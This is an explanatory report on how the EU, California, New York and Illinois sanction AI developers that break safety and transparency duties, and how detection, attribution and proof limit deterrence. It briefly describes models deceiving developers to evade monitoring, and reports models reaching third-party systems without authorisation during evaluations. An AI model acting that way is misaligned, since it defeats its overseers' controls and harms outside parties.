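# Sanctions against AI developers that break safety and transparency duties, and how well they work when harm is hard to trace

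## The duties AI developers can break

A few companies train the most capable AI models, which power chatbots, coding agents and a growing share of other software. The largest began publishing safety plans voluntarily, but in 2025 the California legislature found that some developers disclosed too little, and too unevenly, to protect the public. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require these companies to publish how they manage serious risks, report dangerous incidents, and do what they have promised. A company that fails may face a fine, a court order, the withdrawal of its product, exclusion from public contracts or removal from a public register. How well these penalties deter violations depends a good deal on whether anyone finds out, and some of these duties are much easier to break unnoticed than others.

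### Who the laws bind

The laws apply to the developer, the company that trains a model and makes it available. EU law calls this company the "provider". A bank that puts someone else's model into its customer service chatbot is a deployer, and the duties described here do not apply to it.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and places further duties on its provider. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold.

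The three American states set a higher threshold, at more than 10^26 operations, and count any later fine-tuning towards the total. A company that exceeds the threshold, or starts a training run meant to exceed it, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the thresholds as materially identical in all three states, so a company covered by one state's law will almost certainly be covered by the others' if it operates there.

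The state dates below follow Latham & Watkins, and the EU dates follow an August 2026 alert from another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

| Law | Developers covered | Start | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models (above 10^23 operations); extra duties above 10^25 | Duties from 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
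| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26); extra duties if large | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency agency also receives reports |

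In early December 2026, then, only the EU and Californian duties are in force. New York's begin within the month.

### Publishing, reporting and acting

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers must also keep technical documentation ready for the authorities on request and supply information to firms that build on the model. Those that release a model, including its weights, under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

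The main document in the states is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models used only inside the company. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only report basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses, and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details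 if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is not a violation.

Reports go to an authority, usually in confidence. The event that sets off the main reporting duty is the "critical safety incident", which the three states define in almost the same words as any of the following:

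- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) without authority, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

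"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

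Under these definitions, a spy copying a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. In most cases, neither is a model breaking into a stranger's computer during testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached third-party systems without authorisation from evaluation environments, and also reported testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The state laws would not have required a report of any of them unless somebody was injured, the losses were enormous or the model had deceived its own developer.

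California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay the deadline by not reaching a firm conclusion. All three states require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Providers of systemic-risk models in the EU must also report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, providers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

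Large frontier developers must also send the states a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state office must agree to it.

The public will see little of what developers report, because all three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their freedom of information laws. The states promise a yearly overview with anonymised totals instead, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

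Duties to act bear most directly on safety. The EU obliges providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce the risks, and to protect them against cyberattack. The states mostly leave the content of these duties to the company, requiring a large frontier developer to write its own framework and comply with it. How much that demands depends on the wording. A promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is much harder to break than a promise not to release any model above a stated test score until a named safeguard is in place. New York limits vagueness somewhat by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. But in all three states a developer may loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

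### Breaches in which nobody is hurt

A developer can break any of these duties without harming anyone. The penalty clause of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework, whether or not anyone is injured. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the bill as one chamber passed it) has a nearly identical clause that also covers failure to have the yearly independent audit that only Illinois requires. In the EU, a provider can be fined just for refusing a formal request for information or answering it inaccurately.

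When a company's duty is to follow its own safety framework, an enforcer does not have to connect a particular loss with a particular act, which is the hardest task in an ordinary injury lawsuit. An attorney general who can show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run has a case, whether or not harm followed. But a company can also follow a weak framework fully, and its model may contribute to a disaster without the company violating this duty. Injured people would then have to rely on other law, which the state acts leave untouched.

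Small frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the general penalty clauses in the New York and Illinois texts mention only large developers.

### Promises that carry no penalty

Companies also make promises that no statute requires. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The signatories promised four layers of control: technical and operational controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

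According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord is not legally enforceable, and several executives who attended the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could both claim to have honoured it after doing very different amounts of work. Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

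Such a promise can still gain legal force indirectly. If a signatory copies the four layers into its frontier AI framework, California law already requires it to follow that framework. If it falsely tells the public that an outside auditor has checked its controls, it risks violating the state's ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but under Article 53 providers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of meeting their obligations, at least until official European standards exist.

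### Detection, attribution and verification

Sanctioning a failure requires detection, attribution and verification, and each can go wrong separately. Detection means that someone outside the responsible team, above all the regulator, learns of the failure. Attribution means tracing a failure or a harm to a particular developer's act or omission. Verification means checking a developer's claim, or an alleged breach, well enough for a regulator or court to accept the result. Four invented cases illustrate the difficulties.

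If a company releases a new model without publishing a transparency report, anyone can detect the omission by checking its website. Attribution is even easier, because the duty belongs to the company that released the model. It is harder to verify whether the duty applied. The company may reply that its training run stayed under 10^26 operations, and it holds the records that would settle the point. The California legislature anticipated a similar problem. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, it must consider how far outsiders can verify who is covered.

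Another company does publish its report, and writes that independent experts thoroughly tested the model's ability to help make biological weapons. In fact, the experts had two days with an earlier version. The claim is public and carries the company's name, so attribution is again easy. Detection is a modest problem, because someone has to suspect that the claim is untrue, but the experts already know. Verification is harder. An investigator would need the test records, and probably the correspondence, and would then have to show that the statement was materially misleading and overcome the defence that the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

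The third company has promised in its framework to review its safeguards before its own staff use a new model extensively, but the team is late and skips the review. This breach is mainly hard to detect. The state laws don't count internal use as "deployment", so the company owes no transparency report, and its quarterly summary covers only assessments it has carried out. The state office may therefore notice nothing unusual. If an employee reports the breach, attribution is simple, and internal logs may be enough to verify what happened.

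In the last case, a hospital network fails, and investigators establish weeks later that the attackers used AI to write their software. The harm is obvious, and the main obstacle here is attribution. Investigators must trace the harm to a model, then to something the model's developer did wrong. The attackers may have used several models, at least one of which they had modified themselves, and the finished code may not show where it came from. Even if investigators identify the model, its developer may have followed its framework throughout. The New York act also expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm.

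## How a penalty deters when many failures go unseen

An AI developer that skips a promised safety test saves time and money, and it loses nothing if nobody finds out. Economists have studied this calculation since the eighteenth century, and its modern version comes from Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The argument includes tax evasion and white-collar crime, so it extends easily to companies.

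In this account, the expected penalty deters people. It is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that an authority imposes it. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 million, its expected penalty is $100,000, so a breach that saves it $200,000 is still profitable on average.

### The arithmetic of a hidden breach

For a breach of an AI safety law, the chance of a sanction depends on detection, attribution and verification. A breach pays when

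G > d × a × v × F

G is the company's gain from the breach, and F is the sanction. The chances of detection, attribution and verification are d, a and v, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. In *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), the law professor Richard Craswell similarly multiplied the chances of detection, prosecution and a finding of liability by the expected fine. In this section, v includes the decision to prosecute.

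Suppose a company would gain $20 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early. It puts the chance of detection at 0.5, of attribution at 0.6 and of proof at 0.8, so the combined chance of being fined is 0.24. The fine has to exceed $20 million divided by 0.24, or about $83 million, to make running the test the cheaper choice. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

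| Invented case | d | a | v | Combined chance | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | $83 million |
| Detection halves | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 | $167 million |
| Attribution halves | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.12 | $167 million |
| Proof halves | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 | $167 million |
| All three halve | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.03 | $667 million |

Halving any one of the chances doubles the fine needed, and halving all three multiplies it by eight. An enforcer with limited staff gets the most from raising whichever chance is lowest. Raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points would cut the fine needed to about $69 million, while raising the chance of proof by ten points would cut it only to $74 million.

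In practice the fine may need to be higher still. Deterrence depends, as Craswell points out, on the chance of a penalty that the company believes it faces. If a company gains $20 million from a breach and its lawyers put the combined chance at 0.1, the fine must exceed $200 million, even if the regulator's true success rate is much better. Penalties also arrive late, which raises the fine needed. If the company puts the combined chance at 0.24, expects to pay three years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine must exceed about $111 million.

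### Why one fine does not suit every duty

The chances vary widely by duty. The figures below are guesses for the four invented cases described earlier. The last column gives the penalty needed for each dollar the company gains.

| Failure | d | a | v | Combined chance | Penalty per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing transparency report | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $1.10 |
| Exaggerated claim about testing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | $5 |
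| Skipped internal review | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | $12.50 |
| Harm from an AI-assisted attack | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | $67 |

A modest fine is enough to deter a company from leaving out a report, because publishing one costs little. Skipping a review may save the company far more. If it saves $20 million and the chance of being caught is 8%, the fine has to exceed $250 million to deter it.

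Few legal systems adjust penalties in this way. Craswell notes that they often set a single fine for all violations of a given type, or a fixed multiple such as the triple damages in American antitrust cases. A single maximum penalty for all breaches of an AI law could be far too low to deter hidden breaches, even if it is more than enough to deter visible ones.

### Multiplying the harm or the gain

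Economists usually apply the multiplier to the harm, whereas the calculation here applies it to the gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection. The best fine is $4,000, which makes the average payment equal to the harm. Someone who gains more than $1,000 from the act will still do it, and in their model this is a good outcome because society gains more than it loses.

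A duty to test a dangerous model has a different purpose, since legislators want the company to run the test every time. Polinsky and Shavell also cover rules like this, under which people pay only if they fail to meet a required standard of care. In their example, a precaution costs $700 and would prevent $1,000 of harm. With a 25% chance of detection, any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution cheaper than the expected fine. A much larger fine does no harm as long as courts make no mistakes, because anyone can avoid it by complying. The AI laws mostly work like this, so the gain from a breach is the right starting point for judging whether their fines are big enough.

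The multiplier also figures in the debate over punitive damages, which American courts sometimes add to a victim's compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) takes a similar view and criticises tort law for requiring morally reprehensible or intentional conduct before a court may award them. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will be constitutional. Adding punitive damages of nine times the compensation makes up for a chance of escape of up to 90%, but the developer in the invented hospital case escapes more than 98% of the time.

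Craswell mainly argues that the multiplier is sufficient for good deterrence but usually unnecessary, because the chance of punishment often rises with the seriousness of the offence. Police are more likely to stop a driver who is thirty miles an hour over the limit than one who is five over, so slowing down reduces the chance of a fine as well as the danger. With that added incentive, a smaller fine can be enough. Similarly, an AI developer that ran nine of ten promised tests is probably less likely to face a lawsuit than one that ran none. But this only helps if an outsider can tell the two companies apart. When a company skips tests in private, the chance of detection may barely change with the number skipped, and the case for a large multiplier remains strong.

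Legislators can also change the rule without changing the fine. Craswell imagines that the best achievable risk of a toxic leak is 1% and that firms are operating at 1.5%. If the legal limit drops to 0.75%, the same firms are more obviously in breach and face a higher chance of conviction. Under the state AI laws, developers write many of their own rules, so an equivalent step would be to require measurable commitments. Breaches of measurable commitments are easier to prove, so v rises with no change in F.

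### Why regulators cannot just raise the fine

Raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both produce an expected fine of $1,000, but the second requires fewer inspectors. If offenders care only about the expected fine, the cheapest policy is an enormous fine that the state hardly ever imposes. Becker reached the same result and noted that Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. This policy fails for several reasons, most of which apply to AI companies.

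A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the developer with $20 million to gain is a start-up worth $50 million. At a combined chance of 0.24, its expected penalty cannot exceed $12 million, however large the fine. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) lists four considerations that should decide between liability and regulation: inability to pay, the chance of never facing a lawsuit, administrative cost, and whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither is always better, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape or go bankrupt. He found that using both is generally best.

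Penalising a risky act whether or not it causes harm eases the problem that offenders may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of bursting and doing $10 million of damage. The owner might be able to pay a $1 million penalty for using the tank but not $10 million after a spill. The gap between the expected harm and the actual harm is far wider for catastrophic risks from AI. If releasing a model without a safeguard carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million. Several developers could pay a penalty of that size, but perhaps none could pay for the catastrophe. This is a good reason for the state laws to punish developers for breaking their frameworks whether or not anyone is hurt.

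A severe fixed penalty also gives an offender no reason to stop at a small breach. Polinsky and Shavell's example is a polluter whose waste does $100 of harm per gallon. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, dumping more raises the fine. If it is $500 either way, the fine gives the polluter no reason to stop at one gallon. Similarly, an AI company that has missed its deadline for reporting an incident gains little by coming forward if being a day late brings the same penalty as hiding the incident for a year. Graduated penalties avoid this, but the fines for small breaches may then be too low to prevent them.

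Becker suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. If the fine in the first example doubled to $167 million and judges became half as likely to find a violation, the expected penalty would stay the same. A bigger fine can also make detection less likely, because it gives the company more reason to hide what it did. Craswell raises this possibility for serious offenders.

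Mistaken findings against innocent companies weaken deterrence, because a company that might pay the fine anyway gains less by complying. Polinsky and Shavell's formula therefore subtracts both wrongful acquittals and wrongful findings of guilt. Suppose that investigators built cases against compliant developers as often as against guilty ones, and that a developer that ran every test still had a 10% chance of losing such a case. The fine needed in the first example would then rise from $83 million to about $95 million. The risk of a mistaken finding may also lead companies to overspend on precautions. Under the state AI laws, it is cheaper for them to write a vaguer framework that nobody can accuse them of breaking. That incentive to be vague may be the most serious drawback of very high fines for breaking one's own promises.

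Finally, the people who decide to cut corners may not be the ones who pay the penalty. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell note that awards against corporations often punish shareholders and customers without adding to the punishment of the employees responsible. A company can dismiss a manager, but it can't recover more money than the manager has. For this reason, they argue in *Public Enforcement of Law* that threatening individuals with prison may sometimes be worthwhile, even when the company can afford the optimal fine.

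### Certainty and severity in studies of companies

Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, calls environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement "largely nonbinding guidance". Few economists would dispute that, but it is less clear whether a regulator with a little more money should spend it on catching more violators or on punishing them more severely.

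In Becker's model, whether the chance or the size of a punishment matters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. An equal percentage rise in either has the same effect on someone who cares only about the average penalty. Raising the size has more effect on people who dislike risk, and raising the chance has more effect on people who like it. A very rich company can absorb an occasional fine, so it should care almost entirely about the average, though its executives may fear a scandal more than the money.

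The broadest test is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review of studies from many industries. It found 265 eligible studies in 41 databases and other sources, and nearly four-fifths of their results came from the United States. The review grouped the results by type of intervention, by whether the study looked at individuals, companies or regions, and by whether it followed them over time. Of 25 average effects, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong.

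The results for punishment alone were weak. Across ten results that compared companies at one point in time, the average correlation between punitive sanctions and compliance was 0.083, which could easily be due to chance. Two results that followed companies over time were slightly negative. For regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections and agency resources, eight comparisons between groups of companies found a large deterrent effect, but eighteen correlational results averaged slightly below zero. Only combinations of several kinds of intervention had a consistent effect, and it was small, with an average correlation of 0.114 across six company-level results.

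Simpson and colleagues called their overall findings inconclusive, and the quality of the studies gives good reason for caution. Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence. Many could not establish whether the enforcement or the behaviour came first. Regulators tend to inspect companies they already suspect, so inspections can appear to cause violations in such studies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a follow-up analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies, found much the same pattern. Regulatory policy was the only type of intervention that significantly deterred companies on its own, and it did not do so consistently. Combined interventions deterred them reliably.

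The evidence from pollution control is more encouraging. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed research mainly on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies. They concluded that inspections and penalties reduce emissions and substantially reduce later violations, both at the plant concerned and at other plants. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), a summary of their work, even plants that already complied cut their pollution further after another plant was fined. The summary also cites EPA figures for fiscal year 2011, when companies paid $168 million in fines but had to invest about $19 billion in pollution control as a result of enforcement, so the fines were a small part of F.

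Studies disagree on whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, ran laboratory experiments in which a harsher punishment deterred more than an equivalent rise in its probability. Friesen and Earnhart (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, found that regulated facilities responded equally to the size of a fine and its likelihood. Shimshack and Ward (2002) studied water pollution and found that fines significantly reduced violations, while milder enforcement actions did much less and additional inspections helped only weakly. Inspections may have had little effect because, when they rarely lead to penalties, they raise the chance of detection, d, without much raising the chance that a detected violation is penalized.

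The most direct comparison for companies comes from Earnhart and Friesen (2023), who examined wastewater from American chemical plants. They found that when penalties were both likely and large, raising either the likelihood or the size reduced pollution, and raising the likelihood worked better. When penalties were both unlikely and small, raising either one made pollution worse.

In the working version, Earnhart and Friesen (2014) followed 508 large plants from 1995 to 2001 and compared each plant's discharges with its permit limit. The average plant released about a third of its limit, and the worst reading was nine times the limit. The researchers measured the certainty of punishment by whether federal authorities had imposed sanctions, and measured the size of those sanctions separately. They allowed the effect of each to depend on the other, which let them find that enforcement worked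 differently at low and high levels. Their explanation for the perverse result is that some managers comply because they think it is right, and that a small threat of punishment undermines that motive without being large enough to replace it.

This is one study of one industry, and the perverse effect may have other causes. But the finding that certainty and severity reinforce each other fits the basic formula, in which raising the penalty F achieves little if the chance of paying it is close to zero. Shimshack's *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey that also draws on tax and workplace safety, concludes that traditional enforcement has important deterrent effects but can't fully explain how companies behave.

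### A few rich companies in a race

These studies cover chemical plants, paper mills and price-fixers, so applying them to AI developers requires inference. The biggest difference is in what regulators can see. The chemical plants had to measure and report their own discharges, generally every month, and employees could go to prison for deliberate false reports. The "certainty" in Earnhart and Friesen's study was therefore mostly the chance that authorities would punish a violation they already knew about. AI regulators receive occasional documents and incident reports, but no routine measurements that show whether a company ran the tests it promised. They are probably much less likely to detect violations, and the pollution research offers little evidence on how well a large fine can make up for that.

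The gain from a breach is also much larger. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue, and being a month ahead of its rivals is worth 1% of that, or $500 million. At the combined chance of 0.24, the sanction must cost it more than $2 billion to deter the breach. A company of that size could pay, so bankruptcy is a smaller obstacle than for a start-up, but few regulators would readily impose a fine that large. Delaying a release may deter such companies more effectively than a fine, because it takes away the head start that made the breach worthwhile.

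Having only a few large developers to watch could help deterrence. Each would hear about a penalty against another within hours, and the pollution studies suggest that companies do respond to penalties against others. But a handful of companies will generate few cases, so each will have little evidence about how likely punishment is. If Earnhart and Friesen are right about weak enforcement, an occasional small fine might then be worse than none, because executives would learn that their company can afford to break the rules.

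Because of the race, a company's gain from breaking the rules also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose that waiting a month to finish a test costs a company $20 million if its competitors go ahead, but only $5 million if they wait too. At the same combined chance, the fine needed to deter it from skipping the wait is $83 million in the first case and about $21 million in the second. A company that trusts the regulator to hold its rivals to the same rules has less to gain by breaking them. If it suspects that a rival is breaking them undetected, the same fine may no longer be enough.

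## Fines and civil penalties

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that breaks the EU's rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to $600 million. If it breaks its own safety framework in California, it risks at most $1 million per violation. The EU ties its maximum fine to the company's revenue, while the American states use fixed sums. Legislators in California and New York cut those sums by 90% before the laws took effect.

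### The EU's 3% ceiling

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the ceiling is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

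- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- it ignored a formal request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- it failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk;
- it denied the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Commentators disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to provide information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, gives 3%. The Regulation supports the higher figure, because its single ceiling also applies to a provider that "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information". The 1% figure probably comes from Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act.

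The maximum fine for refusing to hand over records matters most when a breach is hidden. Suppose it were 1% of revenue, while the maximum for the breach itself was 3%. A company with $20 billion in revenue and incriminating test records would do better to withhold them and risk $200 million than to hand them over and risk $600 million. If the maximum were the same for both, the company would gain much less by refusing.

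The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must keep it proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for imposing fines. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if it continues, the day it stops. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years. The period runs even if nobody knows about the breach. If a company skipped a one-off test in 2027 and an employee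 came forward in 2033, the Commission would be too late unless it had already begun investigating.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets maximum fines for breaches involving AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The maximum is 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices such as social scoring, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving false information to the authorities. The higher amount applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one.

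National authorities enforce most of these rules, but since July 2026 the Digital Omnibus amendments have made the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model therefore answers to the AI Office for both the chatbot and the model, under different rules for each. Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a company that defies a formal order for information about a system can be fined up to 3%, but one that gives a false or incomplete answer can be fined at most 1%. The lower fine is an odd choice, because a misleading answer is harder to detect than a refusal.

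The amendments also let the AI Office impose daily payments on the providers of these systems to make them answer a formal request, admit inspectors or carry out an order. The ceiling is 5% of average daily income or turnover, which for a company with $20 billion in revenue is about $2.7 million a day, or $82 million a month. Daily payments suit this purpose because the AI Office already knows which company is refusing and what it has refused to do, so the company has little chance of escaping the penalty. Article 101 also mentions periodic payments for model providers but gives no rate.

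The AI Office first used its formal powers over models on 29 August 2026. According to the Mondaq article, it sent one set of requests about safety and security to providers it did not name. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Such requests come before any proceedings that could lead to a fine. The later steps can be slow, judging by the Digital Services Act, the EU's earlier law on large online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023 and the Commission opened its first case within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025.

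### How the state caps fell

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general must bring a civil case to obtain a penalty for breaching the main duties. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can act without a civil case only against a large developer that has not filed a required statement of its ownership and contacts. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers the same four failures by a large frontier developer as New York's. California's penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

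New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also rules out private lawsuits to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two amounts for Illinois.

These caps are much lower than legislators first proposed. SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million until September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the cut to $1 million among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier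 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she made her signature conditional on amendments, which cut the amounts to $1 million and $3 million in March 2026.

In California, the argument for lower penalties was partly political. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the committee presented SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed it, while the state Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations wanted further changes. Anthropic, which the law would cover, supported it alongside labour and AI safety groups. In New York, the main reason for lower penalties was consistency with California, which Morrison Foerster expects to make compliance easier for companies operating in both states.

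New York's original act set higher fines, but it also imposed heavier duties. It banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit. The amendments removed both duties. Most of the remaining duties concern documents and reports, and a $30 million fine for a late document would be hard to defend. But companies must also still follow their own frameworks, and breaking them can be profitable and dangerous.

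The argument for higher fines is deterrence, but the lower cap was not the only change to SB 53 that affected it. The bill also lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which would have made hidden breaches easier to find. In the earlier example of a skipped internal review, the chance of detection was 0.1 and the combined chance of a penalty was 0.08. Suppose audits would have raised these to 0.5 and 0.4. The expected penalty for skipping the review would then be up to $4 million with audits and a $10 million cap, compared with at most $80,000 with no audits and a $1 million cap.

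### What each cap can deter

The table applies the expected-penalty formula to a company with $20 billion in revenue that would gain $20 million from a breach. The last column uses the combined chance of 0.24 from the earlier example.

| Penalty | Maximum | Combined chance needed to deter a $20 million gain | Largest gain deterred at 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | None is enough | $240,000 |
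| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | None is enough | $720,000 |
| SB 53 before the cut; first violation in the original RAISE Act | $10 million | None is enough | $2.4 million |
| Later violation in the original RAISE Act | $30 million | 67% | $7.2 million |
| EU, false information about an AI system | $200 million | 10% | $48 million |
| EU, Article 101 | $600 million | 3.3% | $144 million |
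| EU, banned practice | $1.4 billion | 1.4% | $336 million |

Even a certain $1 million penalty would not deter this breach, because the company would still keep $19 million. The original $10 million cap would not have deterred it either. If all three states punished the same breach, the penalties would total $3 million for a first breach and $7 million for a later one. The state caps can still deter breaches of duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing a transparency report.

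The EU maximum looks large enough to deter a breach that gains a developer $20 million, but it can be too small when the gain grows with the company. In the earlier example, a month's lead over rivals was worth $500 million to a developer with $50 billion in revenue. Its maximum fine under Article 101 would be $1.5 billion, so the combined chance would have to exceed 33% for the fine to deter the breach. At 24%, the breach would be profitable on average even if the Commission imposed the largest fine it could.

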